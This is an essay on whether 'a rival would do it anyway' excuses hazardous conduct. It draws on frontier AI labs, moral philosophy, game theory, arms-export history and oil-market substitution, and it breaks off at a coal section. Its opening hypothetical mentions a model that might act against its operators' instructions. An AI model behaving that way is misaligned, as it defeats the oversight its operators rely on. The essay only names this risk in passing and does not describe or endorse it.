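# Does the AI race make "a competitor will do it anyway" a better excuse than in earlier industries?

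## What the argument claims and what would make it true

People who make or sell dangerous things often defend themselves by saying that refusing would protect nobody, because a competitor would supply the same thing. This defence is familiar from the arms trade, and versions of it recur in disputes over fossil fuels, CFCs (industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer) and nuclear weapons. People now use it in the AI industry too, where several companies are competing to build the most capable systems. In its general form, the "a competitor will" argument claims that doing something hazardous is permissible or excusable because a rival would otherwise do it.

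A hypothetical frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, has a new model ready for release. Its safety staff cannot rule out that the model would help somebody build a weapon or act against its operators' instructions, and they want a year to find out. Two rivals are about four months behind. The directors expect that if the lab waits, those rivals will release something just as dangerous after less testing, and customers and investors will follow them. If the lab releases the model now, it does what its own staff think nobody should do yet. The directors release it and give three reasons together: a model like this was coming anyway, it was better coming from them than from their rivals, and waiting would have put the lab out of business.

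### Four steps, three versions

Under those reasons lies a short chain of reasoning.

1. The activity is hazardous, and it would be better if nobody did it.
2. If this company refuses, a rival will do it instead.
3. People will then suffer at least as much harm as if the company had gone ahead.
4. An act that leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been is not wrong.

The argument concludes that a company may go ahead with a hazardous activity because a competitor would do it anyway. Anyone who makes this argument accepts the danger rather than denying it. The argument depends on a factual prediction about the competitor, which trade records or market data can help test, and on a moral principle about what makes an act wrong, which data can't settle.

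The no-difference version uses the chain as it stands. The harm will happen whether or not the company takes part, so taking part adds no harm. The lesser-evil version makes a stronger claim about harm, that a less careful actor will replace the company if it withdraws, so taking part makes things better. The compulsion version doesn't depend on the amount of harm. Under this version, competition would ruin the company if it held back alone, so nobody can blame it for continuing.

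Some of these defences try to justify the act, and others only excuse it. A justification shows that the act was right, or at least permissible, while an excuse concedes that it was wrong but denies that the agent deserves blame. Someone who breaks a window to pull a child out of a fire has a justification, and someone who breaks it while sleepwalking has an excuse. The no-difference version would show only that the company may go on. The lesser-evil version, if sound, could show that it ought to. Compulsion offers only an excuse. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an essay on arms dealing from Butterflies and Wheels, makes the same distinction when it argues that people who commit atrocities under threat of death earn some sympathy, but that the threat does not make what they did right. The ruin of a company is a much smaller threat than death, so it should excuse less.

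The directors pleaded all three defenses, which are hard to combine. If the same model was coming anyway, the lab's release cannot also be an improvement on what would have happened. And if a lab has enough slack to be more careful than its rivals, it is harder to believe that it could not wait.

### How much a refusal averts

The prediction about the rival can be partly true. Let H be the harm that the company's activity does, and let s be the substitution rate, the share of the withheld product or activity that rivals replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Then:

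harm averted by refusing = H × (1 − s)

If H is 100, the refusal averts nothing at s = 1, and the no-difference version is true. It averts 10 at s = 0.9 and 50 at s = 0.5. If H stands for a hundred deaths, refusing at s = 0.9 saves ten people, even though most people would describe nine-tenths replacement as a case where "they would have done it anyway". For goods with a world market, economists estimate s from supply and demand.

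Replacement also takes time. Suppose the 100 units of harm would fall evenly over ten years, and rivals need two years to fill the gap. The replaced share does no harm during those two years, so the refusal averts a further s × 20 units. This holds only if the harm stops on a fixed date, as it would if a treaty or a safe alternative were due. If the rival merely runs the same ten years two years later, the total harm stays the same, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with it. With a dangerous AI model, the delay could account for most of the value of refusing. If two years of safety research cut the eventual harm by a fifth, the delay would avert 20 units even at full substitution.

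The formula above treats the rival's product as no worse than the company's own, so the lesser-evil version needs one more term. Let k be the harm a rival does for each unit of harm it replaces. The harm averted is then H × (1 − s × k), which can be negative.

| Substitution rate | Rival steps in at once | Rival steps in two years late | Rival steps in at once and does 20% more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
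| 1 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 28 | −8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Taking part is the lesser evil only when s × k is greater than 1. At s = 0.9, the rival has to be about 11% more harmful than the company, and at s = 0.5, more than twice as harmful. So the company has to show that its rival is careless enough, given how much of the gap the rival would fill. This condition doesn't apply to the compulsion version, which depends on what refusing would do to the company.

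### Acts that seem to change nothing

Philosophers have mostly studied the moral principle rather than the forecast. They stipulate that somebody else will certainly do the act and ask whether doing it is then all right. The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams, *Utilitarianism* (1973). In the summary on the university course site God and the Good Life (*Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*), George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains a family with small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older chemist answers that the job will still exist if George refuses it, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

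That reply contains all three versions: the work will go on, it will go on faster without George, and George's family needs the money. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does most for total welfare, easily concludes that George should take the job, as Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* records. Williams thought this way of deciding was defective for two reasons, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates. First, it makes people responsible for too much, including what they fail to stop others from doing, which he called negative responsibility. Second, nobody can think this way and keep their integrity, because even the deepest commitment has to give way whenever other people's conduct changes which act does most for total welfare. The case shows that "somebody worse will"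 does not settle whether this person should do it, but it does not show that George must refuse.

Jonathan Glover considered a similar case and reached a view closer to the utilitarian one. *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; published in Polish in *Etyka*, 2003) opens with two examples, a scientist who goes into chemical weapons research and British arms sales to South Africa. Glover worries that the defence excuses too much. Someone will always take the job of hired killer or camp guard, so if the defence works at all, it is hard to find a wicked job that it does not cover.

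Glover begins his answer by separating two claims that people confuse: that an act makes only a tiny difference, and that it makes none. He responds to the first with an example. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit is sure he has hurt no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

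The bean example refutes the excuse that "our share is small", but not the excuse that "a rival will take our share". If another bandit will take whatever beans one of the hundred leaves, the villagers are no better fed when that one refuses to steal. For such cases Glover appeals to side effects. A scientist who refuses a post can do useful research instead, while his replacement might never have chosen work for its usefulness. A refusal on principle can also shift opinion among colleagues, and people who refuse can campaign against the research without looking like hypocrites. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when each lost vote makes a small party look more hopeless and so loses it more votes. Glover calls these spirals. He admits that side effects will not always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have none worth counting, while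 a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is much closer in influence to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) interprets Glover as accepting that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference of any kind.

Glover was also unimpressed by the appeal to integrity. He thought that someone who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it may be showing too much regard for himself, and that we tend to slide from admiring a person's character to endorsing the decision. Williams remarked in a later essay that the same problem can arise for people whose reasons for the distasteful act are not utilitarian. The appeal to integrity suits George better than it suits a corporation, though it may suit the corporation's engineers.

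The third classic treatment is Derek Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit first concedes part of the no-difference version. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth is ready to step up, one of the four should leave and save ten other people single-handed, because the hundred will live regardless. So we should measure what an act does by whether anyone ends up better or worse off because of it. By that measure, a fully replaceable arms dealer harms nobody.

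Parfit then withdraws the concession, using a case in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. He applies this to a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to feel. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) considers the same question for the many people whom Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak allegedly harmed slightly and imperceptibly.

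Frontier labs resemble the two shooters more than they resemble George, because a lab's rivals are already building, whereas George's replacement acts only if George refuses. Each lab can argue that its rivals would go ahead without it, and each may be right, but together the labs could prevent harm that none of them could prevent alone.

Parfit later decided that he had got this wrong. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he labelled very rough, Parfit (1988) holds that the two shooters together act wrongly although, judged by the facts, neither does so individually. Blame is a separate matter and depends on what each intended and had reason to believe. A man who fires without knowing about the other gunman is as guilty as any murderer. Two men who agree beforehand that both will fire act wrongly in agreeing, since each makes the other's shot more likely. And a person who would lose nothing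 by holding back ought to do so if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will do the same. The revised view is more favourable to the no-difference version than the chapter was, but it requires near certainty about what the rival will do, which few companies have.

The puzzle remains open. Kagan (2011) restated it as a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. When enough people act, the result is bad, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. Others criticise the defence without disputing the consequences. James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls its arms-trade form the "inconsequence argument", notes how commonly politicians use it, and argues that it often fails to vindicate the sale. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, focuses instead on the seller's intentions. An exporter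 who would sell even if no rival would is not acting on the no-difference reason, whatever he tells the public. The same test can be applied to a lab by asking whether it would stop if someone showed it that s was low.

### Two games that look alike

Parfit's condition that holding back requires no sacrifice fails for companies, because a company that holds back alone loses a lot. Two simple models from game theory describe this situation. In each table below, two labs choose whether to hold back or go on. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's. For now, only each lab's ranking of its payoffs matters.

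A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, yet all end up worse off:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going on and 3 by holding back. If B goes on, A gets 2 by going on and 1 by holding back. A does better by going on in both cases, and so does B, so both go on and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

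In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back provided it can trust the other to do the same:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that winning alone is now worse than holding back together, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from going on. With these payoffs, holding back is better for A when p is greater than one half.

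Trust is enough to solve an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that is sure of its rival's restraint gains most by exploiting it. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists regulation that removes the careless option or fines those who take it, and notes that repeated play, with its threat of retaliation, can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. Motives can also change the payoffs. Parfit observed that people who dislike free-riding will do their share if they are assured that many others will, though the dislike cannot itself supply that assurance.

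The compulsion version depends heavily on which game the labs are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab can truthfully say that holding back alone would leave it worse off, whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, it can say so only if it has good grounds to expect the rival to go on. It could try to find out, for instance by making a conditional commitment, a public promise to hold back if named others do. Whether labs have a duty to try is a further question, but one could start from the idea in Parfit's chapter that a person who could have persuaded his group to do better ought to have done so.

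Writers disagree about which game describes the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because of its dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under certain conditions. In the model behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, because two reckless players earn 2 each and two safe ones earn only 1 each. Mutual recklessness becomes the worse outcome only through the risk that builds up over the whole race. A safe pair can expect 59 each and a reckless pair 68 × (1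 − p), where p is here the reckless player's chance of disaster, so both do better by being safe once p exceeds about 13%.

These payoffs are all assumed, and nobody has measured the real ones. The disagreement suggests that the game depends on what a lab expects from winning. It is something like a prisoner's dilemma if the lab expects to benefit, and something like an assurance game if the lab thinks a rushed win might destroy everyone, including itself.

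### Four features for comparing industries

How strong the argument is in a given industry depends largely on four features, none of which strengthens all three versions of it.

The number of actors most directly affects s. When dozens of firms can make a product, one firm's refusal leaves hardly any gap, which supports the no-difference version. Having so many firms also weakens the lesser-evil version, because one careful firm barely changes the overall standard of care. With three or four firms, each refusal matters more, and the compulsion plea is harder to defend because the firms are few enough to negotiate with each other.

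Winner-take-all stakes, where the first to succeed gains most of the prize or a lasting advantage, strengthen the compulsion version because a firm that falls behind may never recover. They also strengthen the lesser-evil version, because it then matters who wins. That undermines the no-difference version, since entering the contest then makes a difference. Whether AI has winner-take-all stakes is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing the race to artificial general intelligence is much less terrible if the technology gives no decisive strategic advantage.

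When rivals catch up quickly, a refusal causes less delay and s moves closer to 1. Followers in AI benefit from the leader's published ideas, model outputs, proven methods and cheaper second-hand inputs. Fast catch-up supports the no-difference version of the argument but weakens the compulsion version. If a rival can close a gap in four months, perhaps a lab that paused for four months can too, in which case the pause would not have ruined it.

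Race-made risk is the extra chance of catastrophe that exists only because actors hurry to beat each other. The substitution formula leaves it out because it treats H as a fixed quantity that one firm or another will bring about. Where hurry adds to the danger, a new entrant can raise H for everyone, and "it would have happened anyway" is false of the part the entrant added. A leader far in front can still argue that its withdrawal would leave a closer and more reckless race among the rest. But the excuse of competition can itself create the competition. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat digital emulations of human brains for fear of being outcompeted. That fear becomes well founded if every company acts on it, and loses its basis if none does.

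## Arms exports: when a refused sale went to a rival, and when it did not

Politicians who defend arms exports often argue explicitly that a rival would make the sale if their country refused. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said in July 2002 that the result of stopping would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as quoted by Butterflies and Wheels. The Trump administration made the same argument in 2019, when US lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The best evidence for this argument is probably an order that Saudi Arabia placed in Britain in 1985.

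### The Saudi Tornados

By 1985 Saudi Arabia was taking delivery of 62 American F-15 fighters and wanted at least 40 more. President Reagan supported a second sale, but many members of Congress opposed it, fearing that the Saudis might use the aircraft against Israel. In September his administration gave way and dropped 40 F-15s from a $4 billion arms package.

Britain offered the Saudis the Tornado, a combat aircraft it built with West Germany and Italy. Shortly after the first reports that the United States was backing away from the F-15 sale, the Saudis announced that they would buy 48 Tornados. Eleven days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British OK Agreement to Sell 132 Planes to Saudis*, the British and Saudi defence ministers initialled an agreement for 72 Tornados and 60 trainers, for between $4 billion and $5.5 billion, part of it in oil. This was the start of the Al-Yamamah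 deal. A State Department official remarked that Senator Alan Cranston, who had led the opposition to the F-15 sale, deserved a commendation from the Queen for what he had done for British exports.

The United States withheld 40 fighters from Saudi Arabia, which bought 72 from another supplier within weeks. On those numbers, the substitution rate was 1 and there was almost no delay.

The speed is a little misleading, because Britain had been pursuing the order since at least January. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Defence sales) (Part 5)* (2015), a list of papers from the prime minister's office, includes a message of 10 January 1985 in which Thatcher told King Fahd that she was "delighted" with the Tornado sale. In April she stopped in Riyadh to see him. The Foreign Office's real aim was to get the king to commit himself, according to the BBC's *Margaret Thatcher held secret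 Saudi arms talks, archives show*, though officials described the visit as a discussion of Middle East peace. At that point the British had only the word of Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador in Washington, that the king had decided to buy.

This history explains why the gap closed so quickly, but it also raises doubt about whether there was one. Perhaps the Saudis would have bought Tornados as well as F-15s. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported that Prince Sultan, their defence minister, said after the signing that they still wanted the American planes. If they would have bought both, Congress did keep 40 aircraft out of the region, and the true substitution rate was well below 1. Commentators at the time mostly assumed otherwise. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis buy in London* found no reason to doubt that the order would have gone to the F-15's maker, McDonnell Douglas,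 on satisfactory terms, and noted that air forces prefer a single model because it simplifies spare parts. It seems more likely that the Tornados fully replaced the F-15s, though nobody can be sure.

The Christian Science Monitor's *US totes up job cost from losing F-15 sales* reported that a Commerce Department official put the US loss from the refusal at 25,000 jobs or more for each $1 billion of sales, and that the Saudi money helped the European consortium pay for its next fighter. A second stage of the deal, in 1988, was worth up to $30 billion over fifteen years. But the United States did not lose the Saudi market permanently. In 2021–25 it supplied 77% of Saudi Arabia's imports of major arms, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An exporter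 in that position could call the refusal expensive but hardly ruinous.

### Weaker conditions

The Tornado order also tests the lesser-evil version of the excuse well, since that version requires the replacement to do more harm than the original. If Congress had allowed the F-15 sale, the Saudis would have had to keep the planes away from Tabuk, an air base about 100 miles from Israel. Britain set no such condition, and the Tornado was better suited to attacking targets on the ground. *The Saudi and Kuwaiti Arms Deals* (Phillips, 1988) quotes senior Israeli officers as preferring that Arab states buy American weapons, because those carried "the most restraints". Phillips was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to persuade Congress to approve another sale, but the Israeli officers had no obvious reason to flatter American exporters. If they were right, Congress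 slightly increased the risk to Israel by trying to protect it, though the feared attack never came.

Britain also limited exports of its latest technology, and a Foreign Office file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *UK defence sales to Saudi Arabia* covers Saudi complaints about those limits. The lesser-evil version of the excuse has a more general difficulty, because a safer supplier's conditions can do good only if the buyer accepts them, and a buyer who can turn to a laxer seller doesn't have to. The American conditions were part of the reason the Saudis went to London, and Prince Sultan said that he would accept no limits on the use of any further F-15s. To win the order, Washington might have had to give up the restrictions that made its aircraft the lesser evil.

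### Carter's ceiling

Eight years earlier, President Carter had tried to limit American arms exports generally. In May 1977 he ordered that the value of new government-to-government arms commitments fall in the next fiscal year and keep falling after that. He also ruled that the United States would not be the first to bring a significantly more capable weapon into a region, would not sell new weapons before its own forces had them, and would not develop advanced weapons just for export. He exempted the NATO countries, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and promised to honour American responsibilities for Israel's security. *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*, available from the Office of the Historian, acknowledges that unilateral restraint "can have only limited effectiveness without multilateral cooperation".

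The U.S. ceiling on arms transfers was $8,551 million for fiscal 1978. In *United States Arms Transfer Levels*, Carter set the 1979 ceiling at $8,434 million, an 8% cut after inflation, and made the 1980 ceiling depend on what other exporters did.

Other exporters increased their sales. According to US government figures, American arms exports to the Third World fell from $5.4 billion in 1977 to $3.6 billion in 1981. Over the same years, France's rose from $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion and Britain's from $900 million to $1.6 billion. Their combined increase of $2.1 billion exceeded the American drop of $1.8 billion.

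Those numbers don't directly give a substitution rate. European gains more than replaced the lost American sales, which suggests that the market was growing and that some of those gains would have come anyway. The General Accounting Office, the auditor that works for Congress, found in *U.S. Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (1979) that American officials kept no systematic record of the sales they turned down, so they could not have settled the matter either. The clearest evidence comes from Latin America, where Carter applied his policy most consistently and European suppliers often took the orders he refused. Washington had asked its allies in 1978 not to fill the gaps and to limit the sophistication of the weapons they sold, but they complied with neither request. Meanwhile, American sales to developed countries rose by $1.5 billion, so total US exports hardly fell.

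European arms makers depended on exports more than American ones did. In 1977 France exported 41% of the arms it produced and Britain 35%, while for most of the big American manufacturers exports brought in only about 12% of revenue. Many European countries had a single producer for each kind of weapon, so losing exports could mean losing the ability to make that weapon. French and British manufacturers therefore had the strongest case in the trade for saying they had to export. The United States might have eased that pressure by buying European arms, but in 1978 it sold $6.7 billion of weapons abroad and bought only $111 million.

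European governments answered Carter's appeal by saying, in effect, that the Soviet Union should go first. Carter had tied his own next step to theirs, so further progress depended heavily on the US-Soviet talks on conventional arms transfers.

The American and Soviet delegations met four times between December 1977 and December 1978, and the first three rounds went better than most people in Washington had expected. By July they had agreed to discuss which countries should be eligible to buy arms, which types and quantities to limit, and which regions to start with. The talks broke down over the regions. The Americans proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where neither side had much at stake. The Soviets also wanted to discuss East Asia and West Asia, including China, South Korea and Iran. Carter was about to establish normal relations with China, and the Shah was losing his hold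 on Iran, so Carter told his negotiators to walk out if the Soviets raised those regions. The last round, in Mexico City, achieved nothing.

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev discussed the failed talks on arms sales when they met in June 1979 (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained that the Americans would discuss only the regions that interested them. Carter replied that it made sense to begin where neither country had long-standing commitments. They agreed to resume the talks, but a fifth round never took place. Carter's administration gave up the ceiling on arms sales in 1980. The following year Reagan dropped unilateral restraint, explaining that the Soviet Union and most other producers had shown "little or no interest" in limits (Reagan Library, 1981).

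That was a fair description of the other exporters, but it left out the American part in the failure. Barry Blechman, who sat on the US delegation, later blamed the breakdown on rivalries and tactical errors inside Carter's own administration. Worsening relations with Moscow would probably have ended the talks eventually, but the US had refused to hear Soviet proposals, so it had weak grounds for saying that the Soviets would never have agreed.

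### Many sellers and few

SIPRI counted 66 countries that exported major arms in 2021–25. The five largest exporters (the United States, France, Russia, Germany and China) accounted for 70% of those exports, and the United States alone for 42%, more than the next seven combined.

Those totals mix very different markets. George and colleagues also list the weapons that the ten largest exporters had on order, or close to being ordered, for delivery after 2025. The shares below come from adding up their counts, some of which are minimums.

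| Equipment | Exporters among the ten with orders | Largest share of the ten's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Combat helicopters | 6 | United States, 81% |
| Combat aircraft | 7 | United States, 65% |
| Artillery | 6 | South Korea, 43% |
| Tanks and fire-support vehicles | 8 | South Korea, 36% |
| Armoured vehicles of other kinds | 9 | Italy, 25% |

A buyer refused armoured vehicles by one country can turn to plenty of other sellers, and simpler equipment is even easier to find. *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, in The Conversation, recalls that Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said afterwards that CS gas was available from many sources and that Hong Kong could buy it from the United States. He was probably right about the supply, and in a market like that, one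 country's refusal has almost no effect on how much tear gas the police have.

An American refusal to sell combat aircraft ought to matter much more, since the other exporters together have barely half as many on order as the United States. They could not quickly make up the difference, so a buyer might have to wait or accept something it wanted less. Refusing spare parts for aircraft the buyer already owns would have an even greater effect, because rival exporters do not make them.

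But the Saudi case shows that a refused sale can go to a rival even when there are few sellers. Very few countries could have supplied an advanced fighter in 1985, but Britain was one of them and had reason to want the order. The Tornado's makers were short of export orders, and Britain's production line faced a gap of about three years before work on the next aircraft began. A refusal fails to prevent a sale if even one capable rival has spare capacity and wants the order. So the small number of frontier AI labs doesn't by itself mean that one lab's refusal would prevent something from being built.

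### If the rival really will sell

Ethicists who write about the arms trade have an answer even for the cases where replacement is complete. Christensen argues that a sale to an oppressive regime does two kinds of harm. There is the material harm of the weapons, which another supplier may well replace. There is also what he calls expressed harm, which the sale does to the victims through the attitude it conveys towards them, and which he thinks adds up from seller to seller. If M is the material harm and E the expressed harm, then:

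harm averted by refusing = M × (1 − s) + E

If a rival fully replaces the refused sale, the first term disappears and only E, the insult to the victims, is left. This reply is clever because it accepts the exporter's premise that only consequences count. Its weakness is that E may be small, since the insult of knowing who sold a regime its tanks may be a minor part of the trouble for somebody facing them. The rival's sale presumably insults the victims too. The reply is most convincing when this particular seller's attitude matters to them, as it might when the seller is a democracy that claims to care about their rights.

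An exporter who joins the bidding may also make matters worse, because competition can bring the buyer better terms, and better terms can mean more weapons. In June 1985 the British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, wanted to offer Jordan easier credit so that a deal would not go to France or Russia, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's file list. A rival would have sold to Jordan, but it would still be wrong to conclude that Britain's bid changed nothing.

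Some people would reject the calculation altogether. If people have a right to security, a state that arms their oppressor wrongs them, whatever other states would have done. A minister who thinks only the number of people hurt matters would not accept this argument.

### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 restricts buyers as well as sellers, since its members give up using and stockpiling anti-personnel mines as well as making and transferring them. The American Society of International Law counts 164 ratifications, but the United States, China, India and Israel stayed out. So did Russia and Pakistan, according to Arise News' *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Treaty Citing Russian Threat*.

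Those producers did not take over the market, as they should have if the no-difference version were generally true. By the end of the 1990s, the open trade in anti-personnel mines had nearly stopped. The United States had ended its exports in 1992, and several other countries outside the treaty announced export bans, although Russia and some others went on making mines. Most former customers had renounced mines, so a rival supplier had little to gain.

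The Mine Ban Treaty kept its members for more than two decades, though the most heavily armed countries were outside it. Then the members nearest Russia began to leave. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing because, they said, their security had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they ratified (Semafor, *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat*, 2025). Finland also decided to leave. All five gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their main reason, and a group of African members led by South Africa urged them to reconsider (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). The three Baltic states had left by December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Ukraine announced its withdrawal in June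 2025, and President Zelensky pointed out that Russia had never joined and used the mines freely (The Washington Times, 2025).

None of these governments claimed that Russia would lay the mines if they did not. They argued that the threat of invasion forced them to act, as a company might cite the threat of bankruptcy. Fear of a rival has also driven countries to build nuclear weapons. Russia had never joined the treaty, but its neighbours had given up mines anyway while they thought an invasion unlikely. They changed course when they came to think an attack more likely.

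Even then, the excuse holds only if mines would help. A commentary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, argues that the withdrawals mainly let governments show resolve, and that the one option they add, using mines, may do more harm to the countries' own citizens than to an invader. If that is right, the threat, though real, does not excuse the mines, because they would not make the countries safer.

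## Fossil fuels: how much of the withheld fuel others replace

Oil and coal offer better evidence than the 1985 Saudi fighter deal, since nobody can test whether the Saudis would have bought both fighters. Refiners and power companies care little about who extracted their fuel, so sellers compete mostly on price. Economists can estimate how producers and consumers respond to price changes, and those two responses determine the substitution rate. Oil companies and governments have also argued in court that others would replace whatever they withheld, and since 2017 judges in several countries have had to decide whether to accept that argument.

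### When a producer withholds a barrel

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one producer withholds 1 million of them. Buyers now want more oil than sellers offer at the old price, so the price rises. The higher price leads other producers to pump more and consumers to use less. The price stops rising when the extra pumping and the reduced use add up to the missing 1 million barrels.

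Economists measure each response as an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let e_s be the elasticity of supply from the other producers and e_d the elasticity of demand, both taken as positive. If the price rises by x%, the others add about e_s × x% of 100 million barrels, and consumers give up about e_d × x%. So the gap closes when:

(e_s + e_d) × x% × 100 million = 1 million

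The substitution rate is the other producers' share of that total:

s = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

With a supply elasticity (e_s) of 0.6 and a demand elasticity (e_d) of 0.4, the price rises by 1%, which hardly any driver would notice. Other producers add 600,000 barrels a day and consumers use 400,000 fewer, so rivals replace 60% of the withheld oil and nobody ever burns the other 40%.

| e_s | e_d | Share replaced | Never burned, out of 1 million barrels |
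|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 600,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 400,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% | 250,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 91% | 91,000 |

s depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. Over a decade both tend to grow, since drillers can open new fields and drivers can buy different cars, so more time does not necessarily push s towards 1. s reaches 1 only if consumers buy the same amount at any price, or if other producers can supply any amount at the old price. The latter could happen if a cartel such as OPEC defended a fixed price by making up every missing barrel. If the cartel instead kept its output fixed, fewer producers would respond and s would fall.

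The same calculation applies to using less oil. If a country cuts its consumption by 1 million barrels a day, the price falls and consumers elsewhere burn more. With the elasticities above, they burn 400,000 of those barrels, so world consumption falls by only 600,000. Few people conclude that saving fuel is pointless. Anyone who thinks replacement makes it pointless to leave oil in the ground ought to explain why the two cases differ.

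### Estimates for Canadian and Norwegian oil

Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline from the Canadian oil sands to refineries in the United States. In 2014 Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute used a simple model of the oil market to estimate the pipeline's effect on world emissions. They found that each extra barrel produced would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels (Davis 2014). The other 0.4 would displace oil from elsewhere, so s is about 0.4 in their model.

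Lazarus and Erickson (2014), replying to a critique by Michael Levi, estimated that the pipeline would add between 0 and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, though they conceded that the uncertainties were deep. The figure depends on how much extra oil the pipeline would bring out of the ground. In their model, the pipeline adds nothing if the same oil would have reached the market by rail, roughly 55 million tonnes if half the oil is new production, and close to 110 million if all of it is. The estimate therefore accounts for replacement both by other ways of transporting the oil and by other producers.

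The top of the range was about four times the State Department's highest estimate. Inside Climate News' *Keystone Could Add 400% More CO2 Than State Dept Estimated* attributed the difference to the effect of extra oil on the world price, which the department had not considered. Leaving out that effect amounts to assuming that each new barrel replaces an old one, which implies a figure of zero. The department did not have to accept 0.6, which depends on elasticities that economists dispute, but zero was the least plausible figure it could have chosen.

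If Norway wants to reduce world emissions by acting alone, it can make its own people burn less oil or it can extract less. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2017) compares the two policies, taking into account their costs and their effects on emissions abroad under different assumptions about how fuel markets behave. An earlier version of the study concluded that most of the reduction should come from extracting less oil. That assumes Norway cares about emissions everywhere. Extracting less would do little to lower Norway's own official total, because emissions from burning fuel are counted in the country where it is burned, and Norway exports most of its oil.

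A high substitution rate makes withholding oil more expensive, but withholding can still cost less than cutting consumption at home. In an invented example, Norway earns $10 of profit a barrel from a marginal field, and others replace 60% of the oil it withholds (s = 0.6). Norway then has to leave 2.5 barrels in the ground to cut world consumption by one barrel, which costs it $25 in lost profit. Suppose saving a barrel at home costs $30. Consumers abroad take up 40% of what Norwegians save, so cutting world consumption by one barrel this way costs $50.

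A producer with unusually clean wells might claim that withholding its oil would raise emissions because dirtier oil would replace it. If others replace 60% of the withheld oil (s = 0.6), this is true only if emissions per barrel are more than about 67% higher for the replacement oil. If burning accounts for four-fifths of the emissions from the producer's barrel, the rival's extraction and refining would have to emit more than four times as much as the producer's. Some fields may be that dirty, but the average replacement barrel is unlikely to be.

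### Coal in Wyoming and New South Wales

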